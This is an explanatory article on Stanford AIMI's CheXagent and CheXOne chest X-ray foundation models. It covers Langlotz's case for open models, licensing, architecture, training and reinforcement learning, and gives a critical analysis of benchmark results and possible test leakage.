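# Curtis Langlotz and Stanford AIMI's foundation models for chest X-rays

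## Why Langlotz builds open models for radiology

Curtis Langlotz is a radiologist and professor at Stanford University and a past president of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). He directs Stanford's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (AIMI), which says its purpose is "to develop, evaluate, and disseminate artificial intelligence systems to benefit patients". Since January 2024, his group has released a series of AI models that answer questions about a chest X-ray or draft the radiologist's report. The models are CheXagent, which has two quite different versions, and its successor, CheXOne.

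The chest X-ray is the most common imaging test in medicine. *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Chen, Varma and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at over 1.4 billion a year, roughly 40% of all diagnostic X-ray examinations. Chest X-rays are cheap and use little radiation, so doctors order them to diagnose disease, follow it over time, and check that tubes and other devices are in the right place. In academic hospitals, a resident (a radiologist in training) usually reads the image and drafts the report, and an attending (the senior radiologist) corrects and signs it. The report's two main parts are the findings, which describe what is on the image, and the impression, a short conclusion. CheXagent and CheXOne can read the image and write the draft, leaving a human to correct it.

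Both are foundation models, large models that learn from broad data and can then do many tasks, whereas older medical AI models mostly did one task each, such as detecting pneumonia. Both are also vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

The work grew out of single-task systems such as CheXNet (2017), a network for detecting pneumonia that Langlotz co-authored. CheXpert (2019) was a large dataset of labelled chest X-rays, and CheXzero (2022) learned to detect diseases from X-rays that nobody had labelled by hand. The first CheXagent, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), came out in January 2024. In December 2024 the group replaced the paper with a retitled version about the second CheXagent, a rebuilt model with 3 billion parameters. CheXOne, which followed in April 2026, can write out its reasoning step by step before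 giving an answer.

### The reasons he gives

Langlotz explained much of his thinking in a 2026 seminar of the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US national project that collects medical images for AI research. He is one of its principal investigators. From 2012 to 2020, he said, researchers trained imaging models on expert-labelled examples, and the cost of the labels limited the size of the datasets. Training can now grow much larger because "we don't need labels", as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *How Foundation Models Could Transform Radiology AI*.

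Radiology models can learn from data that hospitals already have. *Foundation Models in Radiology* (Paschali, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a review that Langlotz co-authored, describes a common method. Developers train a model to match each X-ray with the report a radiologist wrote about it, and to separate images from reports that do not belong with them. Nobody has to label the images by hand, which takes between a few seconds and several minutes per study. At one minute each, labelling a million X-rays would take one radiologist about eight years of full-time work.

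This is a good argument, but it covers only part of how his group's models learn, because expert annotation still matters later in training. CheXinstruct, the collection of instructions and answers used to train CheXagent, reuses disease labels and hand-drawn boxes from existing public datasets. In one of the projects Langlotz presented at the seminar, more than 400 radiologists and trainees interpreted over 50,000 chest X-rays and recorded how they reached their conclusions.

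His next reason is scale. Language models improved as developers fed them more data and computing power, and Langlotz thinks radiology has barely started on that path. He says medicine is "still back down in the lower part of this curve" because of privacy and because each institution holds its own data. Paschali and colleagues compare MIMIC-CXR, a widely used collection of a little over 300,000 chest X-rays with reports, to LAION-5B, a general collection of over 5 billion images with text, which is more than ten thousand times larger. But scale alone is a reason to build bigger models, not open ones. A company with contracts at enough hospitals could also train on more data and keep the resulting model to itself.

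Langlotz also expects pretrained models to detect rare diseases more accurately with less labelled data. There may never be enough labelled cases to train a detector for a rare disease from scratch, but a pretrained model has already learned what X-rays look like, so developers may only need to train a small final layer on a small dataset. This is plausible and matches experience elsewhere in AI, but the CheXOne paper, *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision–Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, does not really test it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the model on uncommon findings without further training, so they did not measure how many fewer labelled cases a pretrained model would need.

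A more practical reason is to save radiologists time. Most radiology AI on the market flags suspicious findings or moves urgent cases up the queue. "In some ways, detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down," Langlotz told Imaging Technology News in July for *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), because radiologists have to check every detection to find the false ones. He compared reporting tools to software that drafts notes of a clinic visit, which saves the doctor time and mental effort. The article also includes an estimate that reporting takes up 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day, but it comes from a co-founder of Rad AI, a company that sells reporting software.

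Drafts need checking too, and Paschali and colleagues warn both of invented statements in AI-written reports and of doctors trusting AI too much. But a radiologist has to produce a report anyway, so a draft can replace some of that work, whereas an alert adds to it. Whether drafts still save time after checking has to be measured, and the group timed radiologists working with both the second CheXagent and CheXOne.

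Chen and colleagues argue for openness itself in the CheXagent paper. They name two barriers to foundation models for chest X-rays: a shortage of large, varied training datasets and a shortage of benchmarks that test more than one skill. If every group assembles its own data and picks its own tests, groups can't build on each other's work or tell whose model is better. To address this, they created CheXinstruct for training and CheXbench, a benchmark of eight kinds of task, for testing. CheXOne already uses an extended CheXinstruct, though CheXOne comes from the same group.

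Langlotz does not think AI threatens his colleagues' jobs. "AI is not going to cause any problems for the radiology workforce," he said at the seminar. "We have way too much work to do." He also said that "radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't", which suggests that some radiologists could lose their jobs. His point about workload is fair for now, but it is weaker as a forecast because a backlog will protect radiologists less as models get better at reading images on their own. Chen and colleagues, from his own group, want future studies to examine whether report-writing AI will "enhance or detract from medical education". Residents learn partly by writing drafts, so a tool that writes them could change what future attendings know, even if nobody loses a job.

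### Open against proprietary models

Langlotz co-authored two reviews that compare open models with proprietary ones such as ChatGPT. Both deal mainly with large language models, which work with text, so some of their points apply to X-ray models only by analogy.

In *Best Practices for Large Language Models in Radiology* (2024), Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues treat openness as a matter of degree. Anyone can download an open model's weights (the parameters after training), and sometimes its code. Some developers attach conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models. Users of a closed model get neither weights nor code, and typically send their data to the developer's servers.

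Privacy is the argument hospitals will probably care about most. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines, so patient data never leaves the building. With a hosted model, it has to rely on the developer's assurances. Bluethgen and colleagues acknowledge that either kind can comply with HIPAA and GDPR, the American and European privacy rules. But *Influence of structured output constraints on GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a 2026 study of how well AI picks the right imaging protocol for a patient, describes processing protected health information on a company's servers as close to impossible in practice, especially for EU institutions, because providers do not offer the necessary agreements at scale.

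Open models also make results easier to reproduce. A company can update a hosted model without telling anyone, so a hospital that tested the model in March may be using a different one in June, and a researcher who wants to repeat last year's experiment may find that the model no longer exists. Downloaded weights stay the same. This is perhaps the most solid argument for open models, because it depends only on having the file.

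Savage, Kanhere and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Source Large Language Models in Radiology*, focus on local adaptation. Their review is also a tutorial, with working code for fitting an open model to a department's needs, for instance by training it further. In *Open-source large language models in radiology*, Becker's Hospital Review lists lower cost and smaller computing requirements among the advantages the team found. Cost depends on volume, though. According to *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, a survey of models that extract information from clinical text, a local model is generally cheap to run once the hardware is in place, while usage fees for a hosted one can become expensive at scale. A small clinic might still spend less by using a hosted model.

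A model's size also affects who can use it. Langlotz co-authored *Towards a clinically accessible radiology foundation model*, which introduces LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model with 7 billion parameters that runs on a single graphics processor. Zambrano Chaves, Huang and colleagues kept it small because cost and limited access make it hard for clinicians to use the largest models on private patient data. Paschali and colleagues point out more broadly that the hardware needed for foundation models concentrates their development in a few rich organizations.

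In their review, Bluethgen and colleagues concede that open models often perform worse than closed ones. They also note that a company hosting its own model has more control over risk because it can monitor what users type and add guardrails, which a developer cannot do after publishing the weights. They still recommend running open models on local machines. Savage and colleagues see practical advantages in open models but want further validation before hospitals adopt them widely. They suspect that unfamiliarity and a lack of computing infrastructure have slowed adoption. The research group VITALab, in a summary of the Savage review, adds that proprietary models often come with better safety testing.

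In *Influence of structured output constraints on GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro*, open models largely matched proprietary ones at choosing the type of scan and the body region. GPT-5-Thinking was still the most accurate with simple prompts, but more structured prompts narrowed the gap. An open model can therefore come close, but someone at the hospital has to write those prompts. The task used text, so the results provide little evidence about which models read X-rays better.

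### What "open" means here

Anyone can download the weights of all three models, but two have licences that restrict their use. Stanford AIMI's model cards for *CheXagent-2-3b*, the second CheXagent, and *CheXOne* specify the licence CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets people copy and adapt the work if they give credit and do not use it commercially. A startup would need separate permission to put CheXOne into a product. It is less clear whether a hospital that bills patients for reading their X-rays could use the models, and the cards give no guidance. A mid-2024 listing of Stanford AIMI's *CheXagent-8b*, the first CheXagent, shows no licence, so users cannot tell from it what they may do.

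This puts the Stanford models near Llama on the scale that Bluethgen and colleagues use, since the weights are available with conditions. The next model will probably belong there too. Langlotz's team is preparing to train a much larger radiology model on about 1.8 petabytes of images, and Healthcare Innovation reports that he hopes to release an "open-source version" for non-commercial research only, within 12 to 18 months of the seminar.

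Code and data have tended to lag behind the weights. When the software index Ecosyste.ms checked CheXagent's public code repository in August 2024, it was 4.88 kilobytes, about the size of a short script. In December 2024 Chen and colleagues promised to release CheXinstruct, CheXbench and the training code "before publication". For CheXOne, Zhang and colleagues describe the complete codebase as already public. They are less clear about the data. They list it among their releases in the introduction, but in their data statement they describe the release of both training collections, CheXinstruct-v2 and CheXReason, as still to come.

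Outsiders who want to retrain these models also need the underlying X-rays, and access to some of them is restricted. MIMIC-CXR is free, but researchers have to complete a credentialing process and sign a data use agreement with PhysioNet, the repository that distributes it. These requirements are reasonable, since the data are real patients' records. All of CheXReason, the part of CheXOne's training data with reasoning traces, uses MIMIC-CXR images. Researchers can download AIMI's own clinical datasets through a platform called Redivis, but Stanford AIMI requires a separate licence for commercial use. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4, a closed model, to put free-form reports into a regular structure for CheXinstruct, and others may not be able to repeat that step exactly.

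A developer who goes by sahilchachra used CheXOne's open weights to make a version of about 7 gigabytes that runs on Apple computers. The privacy argument for open models depends on this kind of local use, because someone can run the model at their own desk without sending an X-ray anywhere.

### Who pays for it

Much of the disclosed funding is public. Zhang and colleagues credit MIDRC, which is funded by the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering and through ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research. Chen and colleagues credit the same institute and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

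The industry ties in these papers are mostly those of individual authors. Akshay Chaudhari, a senior co-author of both papers, disclosed research support from GE Healthcare, Philips, Amazon, Microsoft/OpenAI and Stability AI in the December 2024 CheXagent paper. Another co-author of that paper worked at Stability AI. The January 2024 version of *CheXagent* has a footnote stating that the work was unrelated to an author's position at Amazon. The acknowledgements in the December 2024 version and the CheXOne paper do not mention donated computing time.

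OpenAI's funding is relevant because Chen and colleagues compared CheXagent with OpenAI's GPT-4V. They reported that CheXagent performed better, so any influence the funding had did not produce a result in the sponsor's favour. The more ordinary conflict of interest is that the group designed both CheXagent and the benchmark on which it came out ahead.

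## How CheXagent and CheXOne are built and trained

All three models have the same basic design. An image encoder turns the X-ray into lists of numbers, a connecting network converts those lists into a form a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

When a doctor gives the second CheXagent a chest X-ray and asks whether it shows a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), software first shrinks the image to 512 by 512 pixels. Hospital X-rays are usually 2,000 pixels or more across, so this loses some fine detail. The image encoder then divides the image into 1,024 squares, each 16 pixels wide, and computes 1,024 numbers for each square.

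The language model can't use these numbers directly, because it represents every word (or piece of a word) as 2,560 numbers. The projector, a small network with two layers, converts each square's 1,024 numbers into 2,560. The language model then handles the squares much like 1,024 extra words added to the question. It writes both yes-or-no answers and full reports by predicting one word at a time, adding each word to the text before predicting the next. During training, the language model handled up to 4,096 pieces (words, parts of words or squares) at a time, so one X-ray uses a quarter of that limit and a comparison with an earlier X-ray uses half.

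### CheXinstruct

Almost nothing in this design is specific to radiology, so the training data matter a great deal. For the second CheXagent, Chen and colleagues assembled CheXinstruct from 32 public datasets with 1,077,494 images. CheXinstruct has 8,466,352 items covering 35 tasks, such as naming the angle of the X-ray, answering questions, marking an abnormality and writing the findings. A few tasks use only text, such as writing the impression from the findings. Chen and colleagues count OpenI among the 32 datasets but kept it out of training so they could test on it.

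The source datasets mostly contain labels, boxes and reports, which a program turns into instructions and responses. In VinDr-CXR, for example, radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities. If an X-ray has a box labelled "aortic enlargement", the program picks one of ten templates that the researchers wrote by hand for this task and fills in the image and the finding. This produces an instruction to locate the enlarged aorta, and the desired response is the coordinates of the box. The program can also use the same box for the reverse task, where the instruction gives the coordinates and the response names the disease.

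This is an easy way to get a lot of training data, but the 8.5 million items are less varied than that number suggests. There are about eight per image, and many of them ask about the same picture in another way. The templates also can't correct a doubtful label. In *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), which Langlotz co-authored, several radiologists and trainees read the same X-rays. Their agreement was 0.92 for pneumothorax but only 0.30 for pneumonia, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A model trained on the answer "yes, pneumonia" may therefore be learning one reader's opinion.

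The January 2024 version of *CheXagent* describes how GPT-4 restructured the free-form reports in MIMIC-CXR. GPT-4 marked which part of the anatomy each sentence described and reworded sentences to remove comparisons with earlier X-rays, since a single image can't show whether something is "unchanged". It also translated the reports in two Spanish datasets. Roughly a third of the training items in that version of CheXinstruct came from the restructured MIMIC-CXR reports, and any mistakes GPT-4 made went into the training data too. Chen and colleagues inspected random examples from each dataset and designed filters for bad ones, but the dataset has millions of items, too many to check by hand.

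### Training the second CheXagent

The group trained the parts separately before joining them. They started with Phi-2, a general language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and trained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in about 2.7 billion tokens of text. The text included hospital notes, scientific articles, Wikipedia-style pages and general writing. They left out hospital records from the MIMIC-CXR validation and test sets so that the model would not be trained on reports it would later have to generate.

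The group started with SigLIP-Large, an image encoder already trained on images and text from the web, and adapted it to X-rays with 1,052,257 pairs of images and reports or captions. They used the matching method that Paschali and colleagues describe, in batches of 512 pairs, so each image had one right text and 511 wrong ones. They also raised the resolution from 384 to 512 pixels, which increased the number of squares per image from 576 to 1,024.

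Chen and colleagues next trained the projector on the same million or so pairs, with the encoder and language model frozen, until the combined system could write a report or caption for an image. The projector started with random values, so its early output to the language model was meaningless. Without the freeze, the language model would have adapted to that output and might have lost some of what it had learned.

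Finally, they trained the joined model on CheXinstruct. They made four passes through the data and let the image encoder change during only one.

The first CheXagent shared almost no components with the second. It used Mistral-7B as its language model and EVA-CLIP-g as its image encoder. Between them, a small network called a Q-Former condensed the image into 128 lists of numbers. The language model therefore had an eighth as many lists to process as in the second CheXagent, but it could not recover anything the Q-Former had left out.

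| | First CheXagent | Second CheXagent | CheXOne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | January 2024 | December 2024 | April 2026 |
| Parameters | 8 billion | 3 billion | 3 billion |
| Starting point | Mistral-7B and EVA-CLIP-g | Phi-2 and SigLIP-Large | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
| Link from image to text | Q-Former and a linear layer | Two-layer projector | Projector |
| Training items | 6.1 million | 8.5 million | 14.7 million |
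| Writes out reasoning | No | No | Optional |

At the published sampling ratios, one pass through the first CheXagent's training mixture would contain about 600,000 X-ray items, or a tenth of the 6.1 million total. The group sampled the largest datasets lightly to keep them from dominating. For instance, they used 1% of the items about whether an X-ray and a report match, but all the items from many small datasets.

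### CheXOne and its reasoning traces

Zhang and colleagues built CheXOne from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general vision-language model whose encoder, projector and language model already work together. They trained all three parts at the same time.

CheXOne's training data comes from two collections. CheXinstruct-v2 has 10.2 million items from 30 public datasets, covering 36 tasks. It follows the CheXinstruct recipe and adds ReXGradient, a large set of reports. It also includes 572,952 training questions from ReXVQA, the benchmark that supplies most of CheXOne's test questions. The other collection, CheXReason, has 4.5 million items from 16 tasks. Each item includes a reasoning trace, the written steps that lead to the answer.

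Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a language model, write these traces instead of radiologists. For each item, they gave it the radiologist's report, the question and the correct answer, but not the X-ray. They asked it to write step-by-step reasoning as if it were looking at the image, "pretending that the findings are directly observed", and never to hint that a report existed. They then trained CheXOne on the X-ray, the question, the trace and the answer, without the report.

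This method can produce millions of traces, and supplying the report should keep them closer to the facts than free invention would. But the traces are written to justify an answer the writer already had. They don't record how anyone read the image, and they can contain things the image doesn't show. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the trace describes the heart and mediastinum (the middle of the chest) as "unchanged", although the example has only one X-ray. The word presumably came from the report. GPT-4 had removed comparisons like this from some of the reports in the original CheXinstruct.

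Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the traces may not match expert reasoning and treat them as a starting point. In the first stage of training, called instruction tuning, CheXOne learned to reproduce the trace and the answer for items that had both, and only the answer for the rest. As a result, it writes a trace before answering if the user asks it to reason step by step, and otherwise answers directly.

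### Reinforcement learning

Instruction tuning teaches a model to copy the text it is given. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, CheXOne generated its own answers, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Zhang and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares the scores of eight answers the model gives to each question.

Every attempt can earn a format reward of 1 for putting its reasoning and final answer in the right layout. It also earns a task reward between 0 and 1, which depends on the kind of task:

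- For a multiple-choice question, the reward is 1 for the right option and 0 for a wrong one.
- For a report, it is 1 − sigmoid(RadCliQ). RadCliQ is a score that compares the draft with the radiologist's report, and lower is better. The sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1.
- For locating a finding, it is the area that the predicted and correct boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together.

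GRPO then converts each attempt's total reward, *r*, into an advantage, *A*:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / std

The mean and standard deviation (std) come from the eight attempts at the same question. Training makes the words in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose all eight attempts at a multiple-choice question have the right format, but only two choose the right option. Each correct attempt gets a total reward of 2, and each wrong one gets 1. The mean is (2 × 2 + 6 × 1) / 8 = 1.25, and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (2 − 1.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (1 − 1.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a stronger push for each correct attempt. The format reward makes no difference here because all eight attempts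 earned it.

If all eight attempts are correct, every reward is 2, which equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all eight are wrong, because every reward is 1. Very easy and very hard questions therefore waste computing time. (Software usually adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero in these cases.)

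To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues had the instruction-tuned model try each candidate question eight times and measured how much the rewards varied. They ranked the questions by this variation within each of the three kinds of task and kept the top 20%. Training on these questions worked better than training on a random sample of the same size. They estimated that training on everything would have taken 6,500 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,300 for the selected fifth. Instruction tuning took another 800, so the two stages together needed about 11 days on eight GPUs. That seems to exclude the time spent on the trial attempts, but many university groups could still train a model on this scale.

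The filter has a weakness, though, because variance alone doesn't show why the model's attempts differ. With right-or-wrong rewards, the variance is highest when half the attempts are correct. That can mean the model is close to learning something, but on a yes-or-no question it can also mean the model is guessing or the label is doubtful.

GRPO also limits how much each update can change the model. It compares the probability of an attempt before and after the update, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio has moved about 20% in the favoured direction. A small penalty also limits drift from the model's earlier behaviour. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout, so this stage changed only how CheXOne used the encoder's output.

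Zhang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning improves the reasoning, but none of the rewards depend on its quality. A muddled trace that ends with the right option earns the same 2 points as a careful one. Training could still improve the reasoning indirectly if better reasoning leads to right answers more often, which is plausible. The group later asked radiologists to grade the traces' accuracy, which is a separate question.

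The stage raised accuracy on ReXVQA from 89.2% to 96.2%, partly because it included that benchmark's own training questions. The finished model still scored 94.7% when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the extra training, and writing out the reasoning adds a little more.

### The planned model

Langlotz's team is preparing a much larger model that should cover far more than chest X-rays. According to Healthcare Innovation, its 1.8 petabytes (1.8 million gigabytes) of training images come from many types of scan. The first version may handle only two-dimensional images, with three-dimensional scans added later.

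It will also use reasoning traces from people, which radiologists and trainees contributed to a project Langlotz presented at the seminar. These match the collection that Sharma and colleagues describe in *CheXthought*, whose published version has 103,592 traces from 501 readers in 71 countries. The readers talked through each case while dragging a cursor over the areas they were examining. Software transcribed their speech and linked it to the cursor positions, and the readers corrected the text before submitting it. Each trace took an average of 6.9 minutes, or about 12,000 hours in total. CheXReason has more than 40 times as many traces, which shows why the group synthesized them for CheXOne.

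Sharma and colleagues tested whether the human traces were worth collecting. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on the same X-rays with different text, then measured how accurately each copy identified findings in 600 images from two other datasets. The copy trained on human traces scored 52.3%, while the one trained on traces by GPT-5.2 scored 25.0%. This gap doesn't show that CheXReason's traces are bad, since CheXOne used a different recipe and added reinforcement learning. Training on ordinary reports gave 50.5%, only slightly less than training on human traces. Adding the cursor positions raised accuracy to 62.7%, so recording where radiologists looked may be more useful than recording what they said.

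Another plan is to train on less repetitive data. Langlotz said his researchers had matched the accuracy of a full dataset with about a third of it, by cutting back on near-duplicate studies and giving more weight to unusual or difficult ones. *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) provides similar evidence for a method that picks training examples using a small reference set. With 74 reference X-rays, a model trained on the selected data did better than one trained on the full dataset on a test set from the same source, and at least as well on outside data. Those experiments used tens of thousands of image-report pairs, however, and the savings may be different at 1.8 petabytes.

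The team also plans to use synthetic X-rays. They retrained open image generators on real X-rays and reports so the generators can produce an image with a chosen finding in a patient of a chosen age or sex. Langlotz said that training on synthetic images alone "really isn't nearly as good as training on real data". The best results came from training first on synthetic images and then on real ones.

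More data won't necessarily remove misleading patterns. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the pneumothorax and miss the untreated patients who most need help. Langlotz's group is working on ways to find and remove such shortcuts during training. He said at the seminar that he expected some results from the new model by the RSNA meeting in November 2026.

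## What the benchmarks measure and where the models fail

CheXbench, the group's own benchmark, covers much more than report writing, which was the main focus of earlier tests of chest X-ray models. The December 2024 version has eight tasks, five of them multiple choice. Scores on those five are meaningful only when compared with what a model could get by guessing.

| Task | Items | Guessing | Second CheXagent |
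|---|---|---|---|
| Name the view | 600 | 33% | 99.3% |
| Judge change between two X-rays | 62 | 33% | 69.4% |
| Identify diseases | 2,684 | 25% or 50% | 56.9% to 90.3% |
| Tell two similar findings apart | 380 | 50% | 77.6% to 79.3% |
| Answer yes-or-no questions | 238 | 50% | 68.7% and 96.7% |
| Locate a phrase from a report | 149 | n/a | 0.627 (overlap) |
| Write the findings | 2,451 | n/a | 0.403 and 0.444 (CheXbert-F1) |
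| Write the impression from the findings | 1,394 | n/a | 0.450 (ROUGE-L) |

The disease task has three formats. The model classifies one finding as present or absent, picks one finding from four, or picks the right set of findings from four sets. In the task with similar findings, the two options differ by a single word, such as "left-sided" versus "right-sided" pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

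Some of these tests are very small. The test of change over time had 62 items, of which the second CheXagent got 43 right (69.4%) and GPT-4V got 26. CheXagent clearly did better, but Chen and colleagues give its score a wide 95% confidence interval, from 56.5% to 79.0%. When Zhang and colleagues later tested CheXagent on 1,926 pairs of X-rays from another dataset, it scored 60.4%.

The score for locating a phrase is the overlap between the model's box and the correct box, calculated the same way as the reward in CheXOne's training. A box of the right size that is a quarter of its width too far to one side scores 0.6, so CheXagent's average of 0.627 is good but not exact.

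CheXbert-F1 measures whether a draft mentions the right findings. CheXbert is a program that labels a report with the findings it mentions, from a list of 14 categories. Researchers run it on the draft and on the radiologist's report, then compare the labels. Suppose the radiologist's report mentions three findings and the draft mentions two, only one of which matches. Half of the draft's findings are correct (precision = 1/2), and it includes a third of the radiologist's (recall = 1/3). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.4 here.

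The second CheXagent scored 0.444 on MIMIC-CXR, ahead of GPT-4V and two other proprietary models. That was a strong result for 2024, but a radiologist would still have to check its drafts closely. The metric also doesn't measure whether the model gets a finding's location or severity right.

### Comparing the two CheXagents

CheXOne has since overtaken both CheXagent models, so the CheXagent scores are now mostly of historical interest. They are still a good example of how scores can rise for several reasons at once.

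| Test | Items | First CheXagent | Second CheXagent | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIIM, pneumothorax | 100 | 64.0% | 87.0% | Held out, later listed as a source |
| RSNA, pneumonia | 100 | 81.0% | 79.0% | Listed as a source both times |
| SLAKE, yes-or-no questions | 420, later under 238 | 78.1% | 96.7% | Held out, later not |
| OpenI, single finding | 500 | 47.0% | 71.0% | Held out both times |
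| OpenI, multiple findings | 807 | 55.6% | 80.0% | Held out both times |

OpenI gives the fairest comparison because the group trained neither model on it. Gains of 24 points are good evidence that the second model performs better on X-rays from a new source.

Even on OpenI, the scoring method changed. For the January 2024 version of *CheXagent*, the group calculated the probability the model assigned to each option and counted the most probable one as its answer. For the December version, they had the model write an answer and looked for the correct option in the text.

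Under the old method, five of the six rival models scored between 2.1% and 7.1% on CheXpert questions that offered four sets of findings as options, although guessing would get about 25%. The method probably biased them against the right options, perhaps because a long list of findings is less probable as text than a short one. Dropping it may explain some of the second CheXagent's gains.

The introduction to the January version gives CheXagent a 97.5% lead over general models on visual tasks. This figure is a relative improvement and sounds stronger than it is. A plain average of the 14 visual scores is about 63% for CheXagent and 40% for the two general models.

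The rise on SLAKE is weaker evidence than the rise on OpenI, because the group no longer held SLAKE out of training. They also changed the questions. The first SLAKE test had 420 questions, which matches the number of suitable questions in SLAKE's training, validation and test portions combined. By December, the whole question-answering task had only 238 items, down from 1,319.

Models can also answer some SLAKE questions without using the image, because the wording reveals the answer. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) gives examples where models' answers were essentially the same with and without the image.

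SIIM is harder to judge because Chen and colleagues list it as a source for CheXinstruct, but that list also includes OpenI, which they held out. They don't describe SIIM as held out, so the second model probably trained on part of it. The score hardly changed on RSNA, which the group had used in training from the start.

The first CheXagent also scored lower than other models on some tasks. On SLAKE, it scored below the general model InstructBLIP (86.4%) and RadFM (85.0%), a radiology model that had trained on SLAKE. XrayGPT, which had trained on OpenI, narrowly beat it on that dataset's multiple-finding questions, with 57.7%. Two larger language models were better at turning findings into an impression. They scored 42.5 and 42.1 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording, while CheXagent scored 40.3.

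### CheXOne and ReXVQA

CheXOne's best scores come from ReXVQA. Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) built this benchmark by using GPT-4o to turn radiologists' reports into about 696,000 questions with four options each. CheXOne scored 94.7% on whether a finding is present and 96.2% overall. It scored only 64.6% on change over time, which Zhang and colleagues tested with a different dataset on which guessing would score 33%.

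Zhang and colleagues call their tests "zero-shot", meaning they did not train CheXOne further for each test. But CheXOne had already trained on more than half a million other ReXVQA questions, which could have taught it how GPT-4o tends to word right and wrong options, as well as how to read X-rays.

One sample question asks for the size of an opacity (a pale patch on the X-ray). The options are 1.5 × 1.5, 3.0 × 3.0, 4.0 × 4.0 and 2.7 × 2.6 cm. Only the last looks like a real measurement, so a test-taker might pick it without seeing the X-ray. CheXOne scored 88.3% on the 171 questions of this kind. With so few questions, the margin of error should be about 5 points either way, not the 2 points that Zhang and colleagues report.

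At least two of the rival models, the second CheXagent and ChestX-Reasoner, had not trained on ReXVQA because they came out before it. ChestX-Reasoner also writes out its reasoning. It is less clear whether Qwen3-VL, a newer general model, had trained on ReXVQA. GPT-4o was also among the rivals, although it had written the questions. Pal and colleagues left it out of their own comparison to avoid giving it an advantage.

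Zhang and colleagues report that MedGemma, Google's open medical model, scores 38.4% on questions about whether a finding is present, while Pal and colleagues report 85.2%. The two teams used different portions of the benchmark, but that can hardly explain a gap of 47 points. They may also have used different prompts, model versions or ways of extracting answers. If the higher figure is right, CheXOne's lead over MedGemma is about 10 points instead of 56.

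CheXOne's overall score is also far above the 77.3% that the best of three residents got on a sample of 200 cases. This doesn't show that CheXOne reads X-rays better than residents do, because the correct answers come from the original reports and the residents had not practised on half a million similar questions.

Zhang and colleagues say they prevented leakage by following the official training and test splits. That should rule out memorized answers, but it doesn't remove the advantage of training on questions in the same style. They also describe their questions as the public test split, but the counts for all five question types match the validation split in Pal and colleagues' table. Developers often use validation data to choose between versions of a model, which can raise the final score a little, though nothing indicates that happened here.

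They also tested CheXOne on less familiar material. In one test, it had to say whether 750 studies showed any of five uncommon findings, such as air in the abdominal cavity. CheXOne had not trained on questions about these findings, though it may have seen them in reports. It scored 81.6%, against 76.8% for CheXagent and 50% for guessing. This score is probably a better guide to how CheXOne handles new questions than its 96.2% on ReXVQA.

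The other test used IU X-ray, the same collection that appears in CheXbench as OpenI. The collection was not fully held out, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as unseen. CheXOne was trained on Rad-ReStruct, a dataset that Pellegrini, Keicher and colleagues (2023) built from IU X-ray images and the findings that experts had coded from their reports. Its training data therefore included some of the collection's images, along with answers about what they show. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether these images included any from the 590 test cases. The reports themselves were new to the model, so the test still has some value.

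A more direct check would be to change the image and see whether the answer changes. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) did this by swapping X-rays for ones with the opposite label and counting how often models changed their answers. It also tested a text-only version of MedGemma, which scored 55.3%, barely more than the 52.0% for answering "no" every time, so the wording of those questions contained few clues to the answers. Running both checks on ReXVQA would show how much of CheXOne's score depends on the X-ray.

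*CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding test. Its 10,400 questions require models to detect a lesion, judge and correct its outline, and then describe it, which should be harder to do from the questions' wording alone.

CheXOne's extra training brought no clear gain in locating the area of an X-ray that a phrase in the report describes. It scored 0.608 on 127 items, while the second CheXagent had scored 0.627 on a slightly different set of 149. CheXagent's score falls within CheXOne's confidence interval of 0.561 to 0.660.

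### Report writing on ReXRank

ReXRank is a public leaderboard for models that write radiology reports. Zhang and colleagues took other models' scores from it and compared them with CheXOne's on four datasets, using six metrics. CheXOne came first on all four datasets by 1/RadCliQ, where higher is better. On the ReXGradient dataset, it scored 1.116 and MedGemma scored 1.008.

However, the group trained CheXOne to score well on RadCliQ by using it as a reward during reinforcement learning. RadCliQ also combines versions of four of the other metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, SembScore and RadGraph. RaTEScore, which compares the medical terms in two reports, is the only independent metric, and MedGemma beat CheXOne on it in three of the four datasets. CheXOne may still write better reports, but its lead on the other five metrics is weaker evidence of that than it seems.

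On the leaderboard, CheXagent scored higher than RadFM by 1/RadCliQ on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus, which are related to CheXagent's training data, but lower on ReXGradient and IU X-ray, which are not. Its report writing may therefore generalize less well than its multiple-choice scores on OpenI suggest, although it is unclear which version of CheXagent the leaderboard tested.

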